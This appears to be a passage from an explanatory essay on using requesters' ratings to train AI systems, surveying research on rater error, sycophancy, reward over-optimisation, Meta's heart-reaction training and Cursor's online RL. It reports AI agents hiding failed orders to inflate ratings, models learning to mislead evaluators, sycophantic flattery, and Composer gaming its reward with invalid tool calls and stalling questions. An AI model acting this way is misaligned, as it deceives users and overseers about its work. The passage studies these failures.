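These experiments use feedback both as corrections, which a system can act on at once without training, and as ratings, which serve as a reward and so affect later work. One of the Qwen Team's engineers explained that the assistant had changed a button in a list when the request was about the text of a button in a popup. Span-KTO used that message only as a rejection, so the explanation had no direct effect on the reward.

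A rating of this kind carries little information. Given how often the engineers' replies were neutral, negative or positive, each label conveyed about 0.93 bits on average, which is slightly less than the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what this costs by giving their models less and less detail about the planted errors, testing the two weaker forms of feedback on a smaller sample:

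| What the feedback contained | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the models only that their answer was wrong gave them about a third of the benefit of a full correction, so a thumbs-down can be useful, at least when it is deserved.

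Other people can also check a correction more easily than a rating. If the owner writes that the factory needs six weeks in summer, the retail buyer can ring the factory, but with only a two-star rating the buyer wouldn't know what to check. A correction also helps a developer decide how the agent should change its plans for other users. The July closure applies only to her shop, but the agent might learn from it to ask every owner about closures. A two-star rating would only train the agent to write fewer plans like that one, including the parts that were right.

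Studies by Liu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues found that AI judges changed their verdicts when given information about what the user had wanted, so a requester's comments can matter even when someone else gives the rating. The evidence that requesters provide useful information is therefore stronger than the evidence for using their ratings as the training target.

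## Can requesters tell whether a task was done well?

Training on the owner's ratings works only if she can tell a good plan from a bad one. A rater error is a rating that is wrong by the rater's own standards, such as when she approves a plan that will leave her without parasols in June. If she rates a plan highly because it includes cheap benches and she likes them, that is taste rather than error.

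These errors have three main causes:

- The fault is hidden. Nothing she can see shows that the factory has turned down her order.
- She overlooks the fault. The forecast counts Easter twice, and she would notice if she had a free afternoon or a buyer's training.
- She likes the plan for the wrong reason. It agrees with her hunch that benches will sell well, and she mistakes agreement for good judgement.

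### Hidden faults

Suppose the owner lets the agent place the orders too, and sees only its log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF in this situation. In the paper's model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outputs by the value she expects them to have. She knows what she wants and is otherwise a good judge. Even so, RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to her, even if another policy's work is better.

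Suppose an honest agent places 70% of orders successfully and reports the rest as failures, while a second agent places only 60% successfully and deletes the error messages for the rest. Successful orders produce no message, so the requester assumes an order succeeded unless she sees an error. She scores the honest agent at 0.7 and the other at 1.0, so training on her ratings favours the worse agent.

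Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy earns a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. They also describe overjustification, in which the policy does worse work to reassure a rater who would otherwise underestimate it. For example, a suspicious owner might give only half credit for an order the agent completes without a report. An agent that sends her a long report on every order would then get a better rating, even if the reports aren't worth the time she spends reading them.

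| Agent | Owner | True value | Owner's score | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures | trusting | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides failures | trusting | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reports failures | suspicious | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sends long reports | suspicious | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the agent succeeds 70% of the time and that each report costs the owner 0.1 in lost time. In every row, the score follows the same identity:

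$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

The main theorem follows from this. If RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy has a higher score despite its lower true value. Its overestimate must therefore be larger than the best policy's (deceptive inflation), its underestimate smaller (overjustification), or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater.

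Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both failures with childhood housework in the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather be playing can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also detour through the living room so that his parents see him carrying the broom, which is overjustification because it makes the cleaning take longer and interrupts their television. Emmons stresses that the definitions don't require the system to understand the rater's mind, since it can find either behaviour by trial and error. The host, Daniel Filan, suggests that overjustification has an advantage for developers who worry about what a system is doing, because it keeps them informed.

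The owner's suspicion alone doesn't stop an agent from hiding its failures. If successful orders produce no message, a hidden failure gets as much credit as a success, however little that is, and a reported failure gets none. A log protects her better if every successful order adds a confirmation that the agent can't fake, and it can correct her ratings without improving her judgment. The hiding agent then gets full credit for the 60% of orders that are confirmed. For each of the rest, it gets only *q*, the probability she assigns to an unconfirmed order having succeeded. Its score is 0.6 + 0.4*q*, which is higher than the honest agent's 0.7 only if *q* is above 0.25.

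Replacing the owner with an annotator wouldn't help if the annotator read the same log. A retail buyer might find the silence odd, but couldn't tell which orders had failed without ringing the suppliers. An AI judge could do better if it read the full record of the agent's actions, as the Qwen Team's monitor did. For hidden faults, the judge's access to information matters more than the judge's identity. The owner sometimes has the best access, since she can walk into the back room and count the parasols. But users often have less information than the system does. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it has read.

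### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues propose keeping the rater but interpreting her ratings differently. Suppose the owner rates two plans that differ only in their stated delivery dates. Plan A lists parasols for June, though the factory can't deliver them until August, and she gives it 8. Plan B lists them for August, and she gives it 3. Standard RLHF learns that plans like A are worth five points more. A system that took into account her belief in the June date would learn that actually having the parasols in June is worth five points more. It would then give both plans 3, because both would bring the parasols in August, and look for a plan that gets them there in June.

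Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four small cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, the corrected version chose the best action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth, where an agent installing software could suppress error messages. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so even unlimited feedback from her couldn't show how much she would mind.

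Outside such small cases, the hard part is knowing what the rater believes. Beliefs differ from person to person, and we can't infer both her beliefs and her goals from the ratings alone, a difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values, provided her feedback would otherwise leave no ambiguity.

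In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a more realistic way to model the rater's beliefs. They doubt that people assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, and assume instead that people judge a few features, such as whether the parasols arrive on time. The model then has to describe how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. It doesn't have to match her beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every set of values that her real beliefs would allow. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

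A complete model would also have to include what the rater expects the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will keep driving well. In the paper's human study, raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences, and priming could shift those beliefs. Similarly, the quality of a plan that starts with small orders and relies on weekly restocking depends on how reliably the agent will restock. The owner may judge that no better than an annotator would.

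### Faults that raters overlook

Raters sometimes miss a fault even when the evidence is in front of them. The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is now in doubt. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

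Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and choose the better of two replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. After training, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

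| Task and reward | Misjudged answers, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF had taught the models to make wrong answers more convincing, for example by inventing better evidence.

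In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and argued that major bugs could explain much of the result. They described problems in each of the three setups and re-ran one, the questions with the Chatbot Arena reward. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. On those examples, the model could still learn to sound right, but not to answer correctly. With a newer model and small changes to make the setup more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

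The setup the reviewers re-ran is the closest of the three to the requester's case, because Chatbot Arena visitors vote on replies to their own prompts. The experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that training on requesters' votes teaches a model to mislead. The other two results haven't had the same test. In a forum version of the post, the reviewers say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

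The figures from before RLHF are probably more reliable, because those models had not yet had the disputed training. Experienced readers with three minutes got more than 40% of their judgements wrong, when guessing between the two possible answers would have got half wrong. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to try. Since they were paid annotators, hiring annotators doesn't prevent this kind of error if they have too little time.

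More time and more people probably help. The dataset's correct answers came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. For code, a thorough set of tests is better still. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the official sets averaged 34 and included harder cases. AI judges can help too, since the large model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested usually recognised a planted error when little else differed. A retail buyer would probably need less time than the owner to find a double-counted Easter.

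### Approval for the wrong reason

Raters can also be swayed by something other than the quality of the work, even when they see it clearly. Sycophantic responses can get higher ratings this way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was so sycophantic.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. They gave the default version no special instructions, told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on a neutral test of general knowledge. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic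 one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each discussed social media moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default, but the default was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views in 72–80% of cases on tests where a neutral assistant would score about 50%.

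A separate group of 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. An AI judge graded the drafts from 0 to 5 and was not told which version of the assistant had given the feedback. People who used the objective version added the most words, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

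Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the discussion topics had no correct answer, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The people who rated the assistants also hadn't written the emails. The objective version may have lost points because it disagreed or because it sounded cold, and the instructions didn't separate the two. If it sounded cold, a low rating for respect may be accurate. The problem arises when a developer treats an overall rating as a measure of how well the task was done.

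Other experiments suggest that agreement can also affect what people do. Naveed and Fain describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. If flattering advice prolongs someone's quarrel, she may never learn that better advice was available, so her rating could stay high.

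Some users do notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. People described asking several chatbots the same question, rewording a question to see whether the answer changed, and testing a chatbot on subjects they knew well. One user, who was relying on ChatGPT for a startup, said it had endorsed every deliberately weak business idea they suggested. The owner could run the same test with a bad idea, such as selling parasols in December.

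This evidence shows that some users can detect flattery, but not how often they do, because people who miss it don't post about it. Noshin and colleagues also found that some users facing trauma, illness or isolation wanted affirmation. A user who asks for comfort and rates a comforting answer highly hasn't made an error by her own standards, even if an expert would have advised something else.

Annotators have a similar bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. An expert with no attachment to the owner's hunch about benches might resist this bias better, but none of these studies compared experts with requesters.

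AI judges can have the same bias if they are shown the owner's opinion. Naveed and Fain had the assistants comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark that the user really liked the work. Excluding ties, the default version's comments were more positive with the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, where an unbiased assistant would score about 50%. The objective version scored 65.2%, so instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it. An AI judge needs to be told that the owner closes in July, but her remark that she loves the plan could distort its verdict, so a developer could pass on her requirements without her praise.

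### Rating after the outcome

The main reply to all three kinds of error is to ask the requester for feedback later. By September, she can see whether the parasols arrived, and if they didn't, that counts for more than a confident paragraph about delivery times.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* without waiting for real outcomes. They trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the adviser could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared two conversations with different outputs. It judged them right after the conversation for ordinary RLHF, but for the hindsight version it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.

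The researchers also calculated how well each customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have met the requirement scored 0.8. Under ordinary RLHF, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero. The adviser learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When training used hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

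Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the shopping advisers. Each participant received a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, talked to one of the advisers and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the adviser immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the adviser again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
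|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two advisers were about equally good. The immediate ratings of the adviser trained on them did not correlate significantly with how well participants had done. Once participants knew what they had bought, they could tell the advisers apart, so their standards hadn't been the problem.

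An AI judge might not have erred less than a customer. An AI model gave all of the experiment's training ratings, and when it saw only the conversation, it rewarded false claims much as a trusting customer might. The same model gave better ratings when it had better information. An annotator or expert who could check the product's features would have caught the false claims before the purchase, so hindsight isn't the only way to supply that information.

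Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when the simulation is inaccurate. The simulator doesn't receive the adviser's statements, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the rater about the outcome. The simulator's own mistakes can still distort the reward. If a simulator wrongly used a two-week delivery time for the factory, it would reward plans that order late, however honestly the adviser described them.

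Hindsight also works unusually well for television shopping because the outcome is quick and clear and depends mostly on one choice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages. A stock plan involves dozens of decisions whose effects overlap for six months, and luck affects all of them. Suppose a good plan leads to a good summer 70% of the time and a poor plan does so 40% of the time. If the owner initially thought her plan was equally likely to be good or poor, one good summer would make her only 64% confident that it was good. Training could average over many owners, but a cold summer would lower all of their ratings.

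Some consequences are too rare for hindsight ratings to reflect properly. Suppose an agent advises 100 shops to cancel their stock insurance, and one of them has a fire within a year. The 99 owners who saved the premium rate the advice 5 out of 5, and the owner who lost everything rates it 1, so the average is 4.96. If owners who were advised to stay insured rate that advice 4, training on hindsight ratings will favour cancelling, because a five-point scale can't show how much worse it is to lose a shop than to waste a premium. An insurance broker who had seen claims from thousands of shops could have given the advice to cancel a low rating before anyone followed it.

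## What happens when requesters' ratings become the training target?

Suppose the shop owner overrates some stock plans and underrates others, but her errors cancel out on average. Training on her ratings can still go wrong, because a policy that maximises them produces the plans that score highest, and a plan may score highest partly because she overrated it.

### Choosing the best-rated plan

The simplest way to maximise a rating is to draft several plans and deliver the one that scores highest. Suppose a plan's true value and the error in the requester's rating are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her rating is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 16 plans has an average rating of about 2.5.

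Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real. The expected true value is the rating multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from true value:

$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{rating}] = 2.5 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 1.25$$

The owner gets a plan much better than one picked at random, but only half as good as its rating suggests. If she rated the plans without error, the best-rated plan would be 1.77 better than average.

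With 1,000 plans to choose from, the top-rated plan has an average rating of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. The gap between rating and true value widens as the number of plans grows, but the chosen plan keeps getting better. Under these assumptions, the most accurate rater is also the best training target, however many plans there are. In the two-rater model with *m* at 1, for example, picking the best of 16 plans by the requester's rating gains 1.77, compared with 1.58 using the expert's.

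### Rare but enormous errors

A rater might judge 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly but hugely overrate the remaining one because it contains something that fools her, such as a fabricated sales record. The size of this error varies from case to case. If the candidates include any of these overrated plans, one of them wins, even though its true value is only average.

| Plans to choose from | True gain, moderate errors on every plan | True gain, enormous error on 1 plan in 1,000 |
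|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

The second rater is the better choice for 100 plans but is nearly useless for 5,000. A developer who compared the two raters on a few dozen ordinary plans would probably prefer her and would have no warning that she fails at 5,000.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while doing no better than the model it started from. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise, as with the normal distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

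The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent this. Suppose the starting model writes a particular fraudulent plan once in a million requests, and the owner overrates it by 1,000 points. If training makes the model write that plan once in a thousand requests, the average rating rises by about 1 point. With its weight β at 0.2, the penalty is only about 0.001, because it depends on average drift and 999 plans in 1,000 are the same as before.

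If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value keeps rising as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they think future rewards could have heavier tails.

A bounded reward also rules out extreme overrating, since the owner can't overrate a plan by 1,000 points on a five-star scale. But she can still give five stars to a bad plan, and a policy can learn to write many such plans.

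### Over-optimisation with a perfect rater

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as a policy maximises an imperfect one. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They used this model to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of *n* outputs.

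The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, the true gain followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's. Here α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how fast the damage grows (it isn't the β of the drift penalty). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 outputs. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

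Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good and give its highest score to a policy that writes far too much. Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true score would rise along with the rating.

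The simulated human's scores defined the truth in this experiment, so they were never wrong. All of the damage came from reward models that had learned those scores imperfectly. Even a requester with perfect judgement would therefore face the same problem if developers trained a reward model on her ratings, and a real requester's mistakes would add to it. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't cover the gap between people's labels and what they want.

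Removing the reward model doesn't solve this either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train directly on preferences and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. The Qwen Team's Span-KTO, which also works without a reward model, could have the same problem.

Collecting more feedback increases the true gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The pattern held even when random errors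 changed a third of the labels, but Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it on human preferences.

These results show a difficulty with training on one requester's ratings. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the owner will never make that many comparisons between stock plans. Developers normally pool feedback from many people instead, so the training target becomes the predicted reaction of a typical user.

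### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta used its users' ratings as a training target for its chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that expert annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use a product. Instead of annotators' ratings, they chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding down on a message. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, and this association was stronger than the one for thumbs-up.

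Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers collected a million examples, increased the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. To test it, they scored ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Nobody had directly trained those versions to earn hearts, so this shows only that the score was accurate before it became a training target.

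They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) but put different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
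| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

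The messages became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily trained version also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

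The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The goodbye didn't make the conversation good, but the reward model couldn't distinguish correlation from cause.

The reward model also penalised some valid refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Filtering the data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

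The fall in helpfulness needs careful interpretation because the score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and the case for using hearts was that annotators may not represent users. If users liked the new versions' warmer tone, the annotators' standard may have been wrong about tone, but users' approval can't justify saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later attempt to learn from users' reactions to a chatbot, found more of these accidental patterns. Its models for predicting a thumbs-up or a continued conversation agreed well with an ordinary preference model about which chatbot was better, but they were unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question before it, so the models scored long answers above questions. Thumbs-up were also common at the end of a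 conversation, where flattery is common. The rate of positive reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the type of request. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involved ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had realised something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

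OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it put most of the blame on feedback, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem to a wider set of causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory could worsen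 sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI called users' ratings a probable contributor to the sycophancy, but never the only cause. Neither post reports an experiment in which the company removed the thumbs reward and kept the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

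OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on the strength of those users' reactions, despite the testers' unease.

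User feedback failed both as a reward and as a check on the result. If people favor agreeable answers in training, similar people will probably favor them in a trial too, so the trial wasn't an independent test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, take expert testers' impressions more seriously, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before its release. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI continued to use feedback from users, but accepted that it was responsible for interpreting it.

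### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has reported better results from training on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), a simplified version of the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

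$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That implies almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer bad suggestions.

An acceptance reflects how well the model did the task more directly than a heart does, because the programmer knows what she was about to type and judges one small edit immediately. The approach is harder to apply to Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting users' responses, training on them and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that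 stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. The company had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures never counted against it. The company fixed this by counting the discarded examples as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

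Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot ask fewer follow-up questions, while training on reactions to edits made Composer ask too many clarifying questions. This happened because each reward scored a question differently from what came after it, probably not because users held opposite views about questions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users need working code, and that each attempt to cheat amounts to a bug report. They add that if the reward matches what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. But the two cases show how easily the reward can fail to match what users want, and staff found the second failure because they were watching the rate of edits. A company that watches only the reward might not notice. This is also Cursor's account of its own product, and both user measures in its comparison resemble the responses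 it trains on.

### Can developers limit the damage?

One response is to combine users' ratings with other rewards. Meta and OpenAI both did this and had trouble. As with the late-payment plan, a gain on one measure can outweigh a loss on another. With Meta's larger weight on hearts, gaining 3 points for predicted hearts would outweigh losing 1 point for helpfulness. Adding a reward can also dilute the existing ones, and OpenAI thinks this is what happened in its case.

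Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition instead, so that predicted hearts count only for answers that are helpful enough. A sensible helpfulness model would accept a goodbye when the user is leaving and reject one after a greeting. But the condition works only if the judge of helpfulness can recognise the fault, and an annotator who likes flattery would offer little protection against it.

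Another option is to predict several reactions separately. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) criticises relying on a single yes-or-no reaction and predicts a set of user behaviours over different periods. Developers can then see which behaviour a policy is exploiting and reward or penalise it individually. For example, they might notice hearts rising while conversations get shorter. Someone still has to decide whether a shorter conversation is good, as it often is when the user got her answer sooner.

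Developers can also stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a drift penalty worked much like stopping sooner, giving no better true score for the same amount of drift. Stopping at the right time requires some measure of true quality, because the rating keeps rising after true quality peaks. Meta's smaller weight was a reasonable compromise, but the researchers could choose it only because they had helpfulness scores and read the conversations.

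Collecting fresh ratings also helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers retrain the reward model *k* times during training, the final true score rises in proportion to log *k*, provided that each round behaves like the first. New ratings can correct errors in how the reward model predicts what people want, such as overvaluing length, but not errors the raters themselves keep making.

The remaining proposal is to use ratings to screen releases without training on them. Meta's correlation of 0.95 supports this better than it supports training, because it came from models nobody had trained to earn hearts. Choosing between a few finished models also optimizes the score much less than thousands of training steps do, just as picking from 16 plans optimizes it less than picking from 5,000. The optimization increases if a team keeps adjusting a rejected model until it passes.

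Screening works best when the check differs from the reward. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then relied on users' reactions in a trial, so the same bias could pass through both training and screening. A developer could train on expert rubrics and screen with users, or the other way round. Han and colleagues recommend using their score alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because by itself it would mostly measure a positive tone. *CharacterFlywheel* still trains on predicted user reactions, but as one of several scores used to rank answers, the best of which become training examples.

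### An emoji and a considered verdict

None of these companies trained on a considered verdict about whether the plan had worked, which the shop owner could give in September. A heart shows that something about a message pleased someone at that moment. Meta's training data also treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users had probably never thought about reacting. The person who typed gibberish would surely have said no if asked whether the fourth goodbye was useful. The goodbyes are therefore evidence against using hearts as a signal, but only weak evidence about users' judgement. The same is true of Composer's invalid tool requests, which exploited a rule for discarding data.

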